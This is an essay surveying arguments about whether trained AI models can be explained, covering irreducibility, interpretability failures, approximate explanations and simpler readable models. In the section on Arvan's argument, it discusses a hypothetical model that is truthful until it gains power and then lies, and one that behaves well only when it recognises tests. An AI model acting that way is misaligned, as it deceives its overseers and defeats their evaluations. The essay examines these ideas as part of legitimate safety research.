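An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working out its position for every day in between. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, calls a process *computationally irreducible* if it has no such shortcut, so that the only way to learn the outcome is to go through every step.

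Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) describes a cellular automaton, a row of cells that change colour in steps. Each cell is white or one of two other colours, and its next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have 27 combinations of colours, so the rule is a table with 27 entries. Under one such rule, a single coloured cell in a white row grows into an intricate pattern that lasts exactly 40 steps before disappearing. Nobody could tell from the table alone that the pattern lasts 40 steps. Finding this out takes up to about 1,700 lookups, one for each cell the pattern could have reached at each step.

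The table is a complete and faithful description and takes only 43 bits to write down, so the difficulty here isn't length. Someone could memorize it and still not see why the pattern stops.

Wolfram found the rule by a process like training. He started with a rule that does nothing, changed one entry at a time at random, and discarded changes that took the pattern's lifetime further from 40. Different runs produced different rules, and none seemed to work by a clear mechanism. The same was true when he used 50,000 random changes to train a grid of simple rules to compute a numerical function. His argument about machine learning is roughly this:

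1. Training keeps whatever computation gets the right results, whether or not anyone could understand it.
2. The computations it finds are typically irreducible.
3. People can trace an irreducible computation step by step, but no higher-level account explains why it works.

Wolfram concludes that nobody can expect a "global human-level explanation" of a trained system. He also thinks that if training were forced to produce understandable systems, those systems would lose much of their power.

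He infers that the systems he trained are irreducible largely from how complicated they look when drawn, and doesn't prove it. One of his own examples also suggests that the complexity is sometimes unnecessary. The task was to produce a pattern that lasts 50 steps, using two rules. A person can do this with a simple design that uses the second rule in just one well-chosen place, but a search by random changes usually misses this design and finds a complicated one. The complexity came from the method of search, and a different method might have avoided it.

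### Predictable aggregates

An irreducible process can still have predictable features. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but its temperature and pressure obey a simple law. Israeli and Goldenfeld, whom Yampolskiy quotes in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), found that some irreducible processes become predictable at a coarser level of description, where a simpler automaton can reproduce their large-scale behaviour. Wolfram accepts that every irreducible system contains such "pockets" of reducibility, but he doubts that they will always cover what people care about.

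*The limited upside of interpretability*, a 2022 essay, applies irreducibility to AI safety. It argues that the most efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment is to run it there, and that studying its circuits offers no shortcut. Only coarse models have a realistic chance of working in new conditions, and they predict only a few things. Ecologists, for example, may be unable to say which tree will fill a particular gap in a forest, but they can roughly predict the mix of species.

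Several readers replied that they want coarse predictions from interpretability, such as whether a model is deceptive, and that these don't require predicting every word the model will write. Another reader objected that the argument would also imply that people can't usefully predict one another, yet they do so from goals and habits without simulating anyone's brain. The essay's author agreed about people but answered that predictions based on a model's internal data may fail in conditions nobody has observed.

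In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) also point out a weakness in the comparison with gases. Atoms of a gas are interchangeable and retain little of their past, so averaging over them loses little that matters. In a brain, each cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The same is probably true of a trained network, where averaging over all the units would erase most of what the network has learned. Gases show that a system with irreducible detail can still have useful summaries, but whether a model's honesty has a summary like temperature is an empirical question.

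### Predicting a smarter agent

Yampolskiy offers a proof that no one can accurately predict all the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. If someone could predict them all, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the definition.

The proof doesn't show how many decisions a person would get wrong, so it is consistent with someone predicting 999,999 out of a million correctly. It also covers only people who can't run the system. Anyone with a copy of a chess program can predict its next move by running the copy, which doesn't make them a better player. The proof doesn't apply directly to explanation either, since people can often understand a clever move after seeing it. Yampolskiy himself treats unpredictability and unexplainability as related but different.

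He also accepts that outcomes can be easier to predict than actions. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, didn't know which moves it would make, but they could predict that it would try to win.

That prediction was easy because the developers had built the goal into the program and could watch it play. A language model's developers can't look up its goals in the code, so they would first have to find out whether it has stable goals and what they are. One reply to *The limited upside of interpretability* suggests how an explanation might help. If researchers found that a network searched through possible moves and gave high values to winning positions, they could guess that it played well without seeing a game. That would help them predict the result of a game even if they couldn't predict the individual moves.

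### Short rules and long results

Lillicrap and Kording attribute a trained network's complexity to the world it learns from. A programmer needs fewer than 100 lines of code, which students can understand, to define a network that learns to recognize objects. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights.

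The argument starts from the premise that meaningful understanding has so far required a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has one, because three rules are enough to never lose, even though there are 255,168 possible games. Go has no known equivalent, and any short list of rules for it leaves out many others that would still improve a player's results.

The other premise is that human-like performance depends on a lot of arbitrary knowledge. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, and that clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts. Lillicrap and Kording cite estimates that people know roughly 30,000 categories of objects and more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A megabyte would fill about 380 pages. If people know another megabyte about each category, which Lillicrap and Kording consider possible, that adds over 11 million pages.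 They conclude that a broadly capable system may be hard or impossible to compress into a small description, and that researchers should instead study how such systems learn.

A reader could understand how such a store of facts works without reading all of it, as with the bank's list of account numbers. Lillicrap and Kording suggest dividing a description of the brain into compact principles and incompressible data. It is unknown whether a trained network's weights can be divided that way, because facts and procedures may be too entangled to separate.

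Go is different because AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game only by playing against itself, so its skill didn't come from arbitrary facts about the world. The rules of Go and the training code fit in a short program, and running that program with a fixed source of random numbers would produce a strong network. That network would therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity, however many weights it had. If nobody can explain how it plays, the reason is closer to the one Wolfram gives than to the lack of a short description.

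Understanding the training process is valuable, but it doesn't replace an explanation of the trained model. The same code can produce a fair lending model or a biased one, depending on the data, and a refused applicant needs to know about the model the bank used. Lillicrap and Kording say that someone may yet invent an intermediate language for describing trained networks compactly, and they don't claim to have proved that such explanations are impossible.

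### Complex systems and the research record

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) add evidence from the research record in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay on the website AI Frontiers. They regard large models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak connections. They think explaining a model from its smallest parts upwards is as unpromising as forecasting the weather by tracing molecules or explaining behaviour neuron by neuron.

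Proponents of this argument also doubt that any explanation could be short enough for a person to take in. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, at least a billion times more than the paragraph or so, less than a kilobyte, that a person can perhaps absorb. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, someone could probably have built a far smaller model. They expect a short summary to leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often arise.

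Part of this reasoning is hasty, because a short description of a system need not be an efficient replacement for it. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every continuation is short but too slow to use. A network may need many weights to produce answers quickly, even if its behaviour has a short description. An explanation can also cover one behaviour, such as how the model handles requests for medical advice, without capturing everything in the weights. But the ratio is a good reason to doubt that any paragraph could explain a whole model faithfully.

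Hendrycks and Hiscott support their case with a series of disappointments:

- *Saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered, barely changed in one study when researchers randomized layers of the model.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to quite different ones in another dataset.
- Google DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task. The parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.
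- *Sparse autoencoders* re-describe a model's activations so that only a few features are active at once. They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and Google DeepMind gave them lower priority in 2025.

These are failures of particular methods, so they are stronger evidence that current methods fail than that no explanation exists. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) also disputes the essay's claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". He cites an attribution method that helped produce a leading image classifier in 2013 and a discovery about attention that led to better network designs. But he concedes that interpretability had not come close to making AI safer.

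Potts argues that networks should be easier to understand than living things, because people designed and built them. This is only partly convincing, since people wrote the training code but didn't choose the weights. His stronger argument is that networks are closed, deterministic systems, which researchers can rerun and alter as often as they like.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) replies directly to Hendrycks and Yampolskiy. It cites interpretable structure that researchers have found in language models using sparse autoencoders, and suggests that larger models may be easier to interpret if they converge on simpler, shared ways of representing the world. It still accepts that understanding models well enough for safety may be impossible.

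Hendrycks and Hiscott object to explaining models from the bottom up, but they too allow for approximate explanations at a higher level. They recommend *representation engineering*, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and adjusts those patterns to change behaviour. Like weather forecasting, this approach gives up detail in the hope that the larger patterns are regular.

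### Whether adding signals destroys the explanation

Walid Saba, writing in Communications of the ACM, argues that no neural network can ever be explainable. His premises come from two earlier works, one by Browne and Swift (2020) and one by Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988):

1. There can be no explanation without semantics, meaning an account of what a system's internal states stand for.
2. There can be no semantics unless one can take a combined state apart into its components.
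3. Networks combine signals in a way that nobody can reverse.

Saba illustrates the loss of information with a neuron that has two inputs and an output of 0.87. Infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights give this output, so we can't tell from the output alone which one produced it.

Different inputs can give a neuron the same output, but anyone running the network can save the inputs to every neuron and see which ones produced it. Suppose a neuron's two weights are 0.5 and 0.3. Inputs of 1.2 and 0.9 give 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87, and inputs of 0.6 and 1.9 give 0.30 + 0.57 = 0.87. If the saved inputs are 1.2 and 0.9, then the first contributed 0.60 and the second 0.27.

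The clinic's decision tree loses information in the same way. The answer "appointment" doesn't show which question was answered yes, but the tree is still easy to explain because anyone can check it.

A harder problem is to say what the 1.2 and the 0.9 represent. Saba thinks a single hidden unit can't represent anything people would recognize, though he allows that a group of units usually represents some feature, such as a cat's whiskers. Whether researchers can reliably identify such groups depends on the network, and can't be determined from the fact that addition has no inverse.

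### Whether any evidence could be enough

Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an article for Scientific American, argues that neither testing nor interpretation can show that a model is safe:

1. A language model can face an unlimited number of situations.
2. Researchers can only ever gather evidence from a tiny fraction of them.
3. Whatever the evidence, infinitely many harmful functions fit it as well as the intended one does.

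Arvan compares two functions that a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth. The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Everything researchers observed before that date would fit both functions. The date has now passed, but the argument works equally well with a later one. Arvan concludes that nobody can know whether a model has learned a harmful version of its goals until it misbehaves.

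The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same puzzle about all learning from experience. Every emerald examined so far is green, but also fits the rule "green until next year, and blue after that".

A network isn't likely to learn a harmful function just because there are many of them. In the earlier example of yes/no functions of 20 bits, a network trained on half of the 1,048,576 possible inputs might have learned any of the 2^524,288 functions that fit the training data. On each new input, exactly half of these functions give the wrong answer. If all of them were equally likely, networks would on average do no better than chance on new inputs. Trained networks often do much better, so training must heavily favour some functions over others.

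The date in Arvan's example is also less of an obstacle than it seems. A network can respond to the date only if its input contains the date or some clue to it, so researchers can write any date they like into a test. But they can't safely give a model real power over humanity, and a model might distinguish a simulation from the real thing. That possibility is the most worrying part of Arvan's argument, because a model that recognizes tests could behave well only during them.

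*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a similar limit from explicit assumptions. A finite set of tests may not identify the right explanation of a model's behaviour if that behaviour depends on signs that the model is being tested, and if some possible explanations agree on every test but differ elsewhere. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) examines when a limited set of requirements is enough for a system to meet others it has not seen. This depends on how the observed and unobserved requirements are related, so tests can support conclusions about new cases only with some knowledge of that relationship.

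Without that condition, Arvan's argument would apply to almost everything. A bridge that will stand until next January and then collapse would pass the same load tests as a sound one. Engineers trust bridges because they know how steel behaves, and its behavior doesn't depend on the date. Mechanistic interpretability aims for comparable knowledge of networks, and Arvan doesn't explain why the argument would rule out this knowledge but not engineers' knowledge of steel.

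He comes closer to an answer about people. He thinks that societies keep people in line through police, military and social practices, and that only similar measures could make AI behave acceptably. On this view, nobody can verify what another person will do, so societies rely on deterrence instead. But the belief that deterrence will keep working also rests on a finite number of past cases, so it is open to the same objection.

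## The reply that approximate explanations are enough

Some people who regard learned systems as irreducibly complex, including Hendrycks and Hiscott, still hope for approximate explanations. The theorems leave that possibility open. Suzuki and Wang's inequality covers only completely faithful explanations, Rao's complexity gap may amount to one wrong answer on one input, and the hardness results for circuits require an exact match with the network. No science meets such a standard. People learn from maps, weather forecasts and the laws of gases even though all of them get some things wrong, so on this view nobody needed the exact explanations that the theorems rule out.

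Approximation doesn't always help, however. Most functions of 20 bits still need an explanation of about 26 pages, even if it is allowed to be wrong on 10% of inputs. The reply therefore works only for functions that have short approximations.

### When a small tree can come close

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, studied this question for decision trees. They start with a yes/no function to explain and a supply of simple questions that the tree may ask, such as "Is the income above $50,000?" They measure a tree by its depth, which is the largest number of questions it asks about any input. The error is the average error over inputs from a given distribution. They then define three properties:

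- A function is *approximable* if, for every distribution and every permitted error above zero, some finite tree stays within that error. The tree may be as large as necessary.
- It is *interpretable* if one formula gives a maximum depth for each permitted error, and that depth is enough under every distribution once the permitted error is small enough. How small may depend on the distribution.
- It is *uniformly interpretable* if the formula works for every distribution and every permitted error.

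The theorem assumes that the questions are simple in a technical sense. There must be a limit on how many points they can divide up in every possible way. (Straight cuts across a plane can do this to three points but never to four.) Exactly one of these cases then holds:

1. The function is not approximable.
2. It is approximable but not interpretable.
3. It is uniformly interpretable, and a single depth is enough for every distribution and every permitted error.

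Their example is a disk. Suppose a function answers yes for points inside a circle of radius 1 and no for points outside it.

If the tree may only make vertical cuts, it can test whether a point lies to the left of some line, but not how high the point is. It therefore gives the same answer for the centre of the circle and a point two units directly above it. If each of these points makes up half the data, every such tree is wrong half the time, so the disk is not approximable.

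If the tree may cut in any direction, its cuts can form a polygon that follows the circle as closely as needed, which is enough for any single data distribution. But a polygon always differs slightly from the circle, and the data may lie in a thin ring where the two differ. Thinner rings require more sides, without limit, so the disk is approximable but not interpretable.

Now suppose that no data fall in a gap just outside the circle, between radius 1 and radius 1.1. A regular octagon fits inside this gap, with its sides touching the circle and its corners reaching 1.08. A tree that tests a point against each of the eight sides will always classify it correctly, wherever else the data lie. A gap of 0.01 needs 23 sides and a gap of 0.0001 needs 223, but the number is fixed for any given gap, so the disk is then uniformly interpretable.

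The theorem excludes cases in between, such as functions whose trees grow slowly as the permitted error shrinks. If there is any general guarantee on the depth, even one that grows exponentially, then some constant depth is enough. Bressan and colleagues prove the same for other measures of size.

The proof starts from a very weak requirement, such as that a tree be wrong at most 40% of the time. Suppose first that no fixed depth meets this requirement under every distribution. Then one can build a mixture that gives half the weight to one distribution, a quarter to a harder one, and so on. A tree with a small overall error must do reasonably well on many of these components, and someone who knows the proposed formula can choose components hard enough to make it fail.

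Suppose instead that some fixed depth meets the demand. By a theorem from game theory, any finite set of inputs then has a weighted collection of trees of that depth in which at most 40% of the votes on each input are wrong, so the majority is always right. A fixed number of trees from the collection is enough to keep the majority right, and stacking them one below another gives a single tree of fixed depth. A large enough sample of inputs can approximate the whole distribution with arbitrarily small error.

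Even if a tree's depth is fixed, the tree itself may have to change as the allowed error shrinks. Suppose the data are whole numbers, with 0 occurring half the time, 1 a quarter of the time, 2 an eighth, and so on, and the function picks out 0. If each question in the tree can test only whether a number lies between 1 and some limit, a tree with one question and a limit of 10 is wrong about once in 2,000 cases. Raising the limit reduces the error without adding a question, but never removes it entirely.

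The theorem supports the reply by showing that some functions have approximations whose size stays fixed however small the permitted average error. But Bressan and colleagues prove only that such a tree exists. They do not address how hard it is to find, and its fixed size may be huge. A more general version of their result gives an explicit limit on the depth. If trees of depth 3 are always wrong at most 40% of the time, the limit is about 590 questions for an error of 1%.

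The constant matters most when all the features are yes/no facts. A tree that tests every feature can then reproduce any function exactly, so the third case always holds. Even a random function of 20 bits is uniformly interpretable, at depth 20, although its tree may have over a million endpoints. A function can therefore be "interpretable" in this theorem's sense even if its tree is too large for a person to take in.

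### Short local explanations with a guarantee

Rao's results for small regions suggest that a model that no small tree can approximate may still have short explanations of single outputs. Perhaps the simplest kind is a *certificate*, which *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) defines as a set of an input's features that determines the output. In the clinic's decision tree, "the patient is under a year old" is a certificate for any infant, who gets an appointment whatever the other answers are. A certificate for a patient who doesn't get an appointment needs all three facts. If the eight combinations of answers are equally common, seven have a certificate with one fact and one needs three, so the average, called the tree's *average certificate complexity*, is 1.25.

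In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) allow a certificate to have exceptions, as an anchor does, which can make it much shorter. For example, 99% of the applicants who share one fact may get the same decision, when only the complete application would guarantee it.

The method finds certificates by running the model on chosen inputs, without looking inside it. The user chooses ε and δ. Given a random input, the method has a probability of at least 1 − δ of returning a certificate that fails for at most a share ε of the inputs that match it. The certificate's size is at most polynomial in the average certificate complexity, 1/ε, and 1/δ. The number of model runs is at most polynomial in these quantities and the number of features. The size limit doesn't depend on the number of features, so a model with thousands of irrelevant features can still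 have short certificates.

At each step, the method estimates how often the output changes when a few features are replaced at random, then adds the one fact that would reduce those changes the most. Suppose a model has 100 features and approves an applicant when exactly one of two particular features is present. If each feature has a 10% chance of being replaced by the result of a coin toss, the output changes 9.5% of the time. Fixing either of the two relevant features reduces this to 5%, while fixing any other feature leaves it at 9.5%.

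The standard way of finding anchors fails here. It adds whichever fact most increases the share of matching inputs with the same outcome, but no single fact increases that share, so the method may include all 98 irrelevant features before it finds the pair.

The new method picks facts that trace one path through a decision tree that approximates the whole model. All the certificates are therefore consistent with a single global approximation, even though nobody could read it. The method never builds the rest of the tree, which may be far too large, since a path of 30 questions can belong to a tree with a billion endpoints.

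The method of Blanc and colleagues does not contradict the result that finding the smallest set of facts behind a network's decision is intractable. Their method may fail on some inputs, and they compare the length of its certificates with the model's average, not with the shortest certificate for each input.

This guarantee can be weak because a polynomial bound can still be enormous. If the average certificate has two facts, and ε and δ are both 10%, the steps of the proof give a maximum size of roughly 10^58 facts, ignoring constants, which is more than the number of features in any model. Certificates may be far shorter in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

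The theorem also assumes that features are yes/no and that every combination of them is equally common. Real applicants don't fit these assumptions, so a certificate that holds for 95% of all combinations might fail for most of the people who apply. Blanc and colleagues don't think the assumptions are essential, but their proof relies on them.

### Idealization

The philosophical case for approximate explanations starts from scientists' use of false assumptions. Under the ideal gas law, a gas's pressure times its volume equals the amount of gas times its temperature times a constant. The law assumes that the particles don't interact, which is false of every gas. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, calls an intentional distortion like this an *idealization*. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the law differs by only about 0.4% from the van der Waals equation, which allows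 for interactions. If the gas is compressed to a fiftieth of its volume, the law gives a pressure about 25% higher than the equation does.

In *True Enough*, Elgin (2004) calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods". They diverge from the facts, but make the features they share with the facts easier to see. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) adds that a scientific model *ought* to neglect some details, because too much information hides patterns. If that is right, a complete list of an AI model's weights is often a worse explanation than a shorter one.

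Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, gives the example of game theory, which can explain why both bacteria and governments cooperate, partly by assuming that successful strategies spread in proportion to their success. Adding the actual genetics would describe the bacteria more accurately but hide what they have in common with governments. Philosophers disagree about whether the false assumption adds to understanding or only makes the true parts easier to grasp. Potochnik takes the first view but reports that both sides still require some degree of accuracy. For AI, this disagreement matters little, since on either view some, but not all, inexact explanations can provide understanding.

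The philosopher Will Fleisher applied this idea to AI in 2022. As Sullivan summarizes the argument, feature attribution methods simplify a model, identify the features that made a difference, and focus on one causal pattern. One such method is LIME, which alters an input in many ways, runs the model on each version, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weighted sum misrepresents how the model works, but it may correctly show that high debt was the main reason for a refusal. On Fleisher's view, this misrepresentation does not count against LIME, just as the false assumption that particles do not interact does not count against the gas law.

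Sullivan replies that a method can aim at idealization and fail. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that treated deposits from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while deposits from farms travelled much further. The simplification saved computation but attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and it was later dropped. Unlike the gas law, which distorts something that makes almost no difference to the pressure under ordinary conditions, the nitrogen model distorted something that changed the answer to the question people were asking.

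To tell the two apart, Sullivan suggests checking whether the explanation gives the same outputs as the model. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan also suggests removing the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and seeing whether the decision stays the same. Sullivan knows of no experiment that matches this test exactly, but other researchers have built models that make LIME and SHAP hide the most important feature. Sullivan concludes that both methods currently fall short as idealizations.

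The second test is close to the sufficiency measure that Shanklin and colleagues studied. A certificate with a small error passes a version of this test by design, because the decision usually stays the same when every feature outside the certificate is changed at random. Such a certificate seems a better basis than LIME for the comparison with gases, although the changed inputs have to resemble ones that actually occur.

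For scientists, the comparison with the gas law is also limited, because the law describes gases, while an explanation of a medical model describes the model rather than the disease. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model doesn't show how the disease works, because the way the model reaches correct predictions may not match the disease's mechanism.

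### Whether complexity prevents explanation

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) make the bolder claim that complexity never makes a model inexplicable. Their example is an 18-layer network that classifies the density of breast tissue in mammograms. On one traditional account, explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and particular facts. Someone could list every weight, the network's structure and the values of the pixels, add the rule that the network chooses the most probable class, and deduce the classification. A larger network only makes the deduction longer, so it is no less explainable. They make similar arguments for three other accounts of explanation, based on statistical laws, causes and mechanisms.

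They accept that nobody may understand such an explanation, and they see this as the problem. They propose to solve it by *interpretation*, which means turning an explanation into one that people find easier to understand. One way is to replace the network with a simpler function whose outputs are close to the network's. Another is to explain fewer cases.

This doesn't refute the impossibility results, which concern explanations that people can survey. But as Potts pointed out, researchers can rerun a network as often as they like, so they can measure how far an approximate explanation departs from it.

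### Stating where an explanation fails

An approximation can mislead anyone who doesn't know its limits. Engineers can use Newton's laws for bridges because they know that the laws break down at very large and very small scales. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) argues that someone who relies on an approximate explanation must know where it is reliable, where it fails and where its reliability is unknown. It finds that explanation methods mostly don't provide this information. Experts may be able to work out the limits themselves, but a refused loan applicant probably can't.

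Technical choices can hide the limits of an explanation. To score part of an image, a method has to replace it with something else. If it uses grey, parts that are already grey will seem to have no effect. If it uses a blurred copy, only fine texture will seem to matter, and the network will appear to ignore colour. The scores measure different things depending on the replacement, but the highlighted image looks like a general account of what the network uses.

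A natural answer is to state the domain and error of every approximate explanation. For example, the octagon explains the disk perfectly only for someone who knows not to use it inside the gap. A bank that explained its model this way would have to tell borderline applicants that the explanation may not cover them.

*Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (2024) automates this for simple models that imitate a complex one near a single input. It searches for the largest box around the input in which the two models' predictions differ by no more than a chosen limit. For example, the box might cover incomes from $40,000 to $60,000 and debts up to $10,000. The predictions must stay within the limit on at least 99% of the box's volume, with 99% confidence. For one box chosen in advance, testing 459 random points without a failure would establish this. Searching through many boxes requires more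 care because one might pass by luck.

The box can also reveal a false claim in the explanation. If the claim is that debt doesn't matter when it does, the box can't extend far in the direction of debt, because the two models soon give different outputs. The box therefore provides some of the guarantee about nearby inputs that Günther and colleagues found missing from local explanations.

The choice of error measure still matters, because a small share of the possible inputs, measured by volume, can contain all the actual people. In the earlier example, a bank records each income twice, and the two figures never differ by more than 1%. If a box covers both figures from zero to $100,000, all actual applicants fall in a strip covering about 1% of its area. The explanation could be wrong about every one of them and still meet the guarantee. Testing on actual applications would fix this only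 while future applicants resemble past ones, and even then the rare errors may be the ones that matter.

Stating the domain where an explanation applies also shows what is lost by keeping it simple. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) describes a trade-off between how complex an explanation is, how faithful it is, and how many inputs it covers. Within a tenth of the radius on either side of any point on the disk's edge, one straight cut strays from the circle by only about 0.5% of the radius. Covering the whole circle requires more cuts or a larger error. The domain can also be complex to describe. A box-shaped domain for a model with 1,000 features needs up to 2,000 numbers to describe its limits, so the statement of where an explanation works may become harder to read than the explanation.

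Even many reliable local explanations may not add up to a global one. Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that explaining a system piece by piece fails to show how it works as a whole, which people need to know to judge whether it is safe. They recommend looking for mechanisms instead. Explanations of mechanisms can also have a stated domain and error, like the circuits that Hadad and colleagues verified for small image networks.

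## The reply that simpler models should be built instead

When a model comes with an approximate explanation, people have to check both the model and the explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions that seriously affect people, such as bail or medical treatment, developers should instead build a model that people can read directly, so that they only have the model to check.

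The argument accepts that a separate explanation can't be perfect. If an explanation agreed completely with a model, people could use the explanation and throw the model away. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and someone who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust it in any particular case. The argument is close to Rao's complexity gap theorem but doesn't measure length. It assumes that the explanation could do the model's job, which is usually true for a model that sorts loan applicants but false for a chess program that searches every continuation. Rudin concludes that people should replace the model, while defenders of approximate explanations conclude that people should accept some error.

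Even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can be wrong about how the model works. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that the formula depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that uses race could match the scores well even if COMPAS never uses it.

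### Three rules and a secret formula

Rudin compares COMPAS with a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.

If none of the three rules applies, the model predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of both kinds of error are similar to those of COMPAS. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake.

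Another model in the same paper estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release. It adds one point for being 18 to 24, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and up to two for the number of prior arrests. It subtracts one for being 40 or older. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, 0 means 26.9%, 1 means 50%, and the maximum of 4 means 95.3%. A judge can see at once that the score leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and can take it into account separately.

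The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it seems. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin points out that people could probably read it if the company published it. The comparison shows that courts don't need a secret formula, but it doesn't show that a few rules can replace a complicated learned model. Better evidence comes from studies in which readable models predicted re-arrest about as well as standard machine learning methods. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Being able to read the results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes improved the predictions more than changing the method did.

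The program that produced the three rules looks for the list that minimizes the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if this lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is intractable in the worst case, but the program found it for the Florida data in under a minute.

Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable one performs equally well. A weaker rule would make sellers of opaque models report how well readable ones perform. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that readable models can't handle many real problems adequately, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average. The proposed ban allows for this because it applies only when performance is equal, so the disagreement is about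 how often that happens.

### Simple models among equally good ones

Many models often fit the same data equally well. This Rashomon property makes feature rankings unstable, but it can also be a reason to expect that a simple model exists. Semenova, Rudin and Parr developed this idea in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). The *Rashomon set* is their name for the models whose error is within a chosen margin of the best model's error.

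Suppose the complicated models are smooth curves, and every curve is within 0.05 of a staircase with a few steps. If the Rashomon set contains everything within 0.05 of some curve, it must contain a staircase, but it may not if it contains only a few isolated curves. So the argument needs a large set of good models, and simple models that can closely imitate complicated ones.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, explain why the set is often large. By noise they mean chance in the outcomes, such as whether a released prisoner happens to find a job. Their argument has four steps:

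1. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to another.
2. Models that fit the training data well therefore do worse on new data.
3. Analysts notice this and switch to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best one, so an even simpler model is likely to be among them.

For example, suppose one model is wrong in 5% of cases and another in 7%. If chance then reverses 20% of the outcomes, their error rates become 23% and 24.2%, so the gap shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.2. On a test of 1,000 cases, the typical sampling error in the better model's rate also grows from 0.7 points to 1.3. These changes make it hard to tell which model is better and leave little reason to prefer the complicated one. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that this applies even if a complex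 process generated the data.

When Semenova and colleagues added noise to four datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell. On 19 datasets, simpler classes of models had a larger share of good models. They show that each step of their argument is reasonable in some natural setting, but they don't prove that every noisy problem has a simple solution. The amount of data matters too. With a million cases instead of 1,000, the sampling error falls from 1.3 points to 0.04, and a gap of 1.2 points is easy to see. The argument is therefore strongest for data with noisy outcomes and a limited number of cases, which courts and hospitals often have.

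### Where the argument stops

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that the argument for simpler models doesn't extend to everything. In vision, there is little noise in the right answer, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin puts language in the same category, and says that "unimaginably complex" networks dominate both.

Language doesn't fit this category well, because many different words can reasonably come next in a sentence. If noise were enough, some simple model would predict text as well as a large one. The second condition is probably the one that fails, since no known class of simple models comes close to imitating a large language model. One reason would be the facts that Lillicrap and Kording list, such as what balloons are made of.

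Nobody has a readable model that does what a large language model does, but researchers can make a language model more readable than usual and measure the trade-offs.

### Language models with few connections

In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models at OpenAI in which most of these connections are missing. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until the sparsest models had only about one in 1,000 left.

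The models learned to write Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while everything outside the circuit was held at its average value. The circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

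The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and similar small parts) and nine connections. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit alone does the task almost perfectly, and the model does badly without it.

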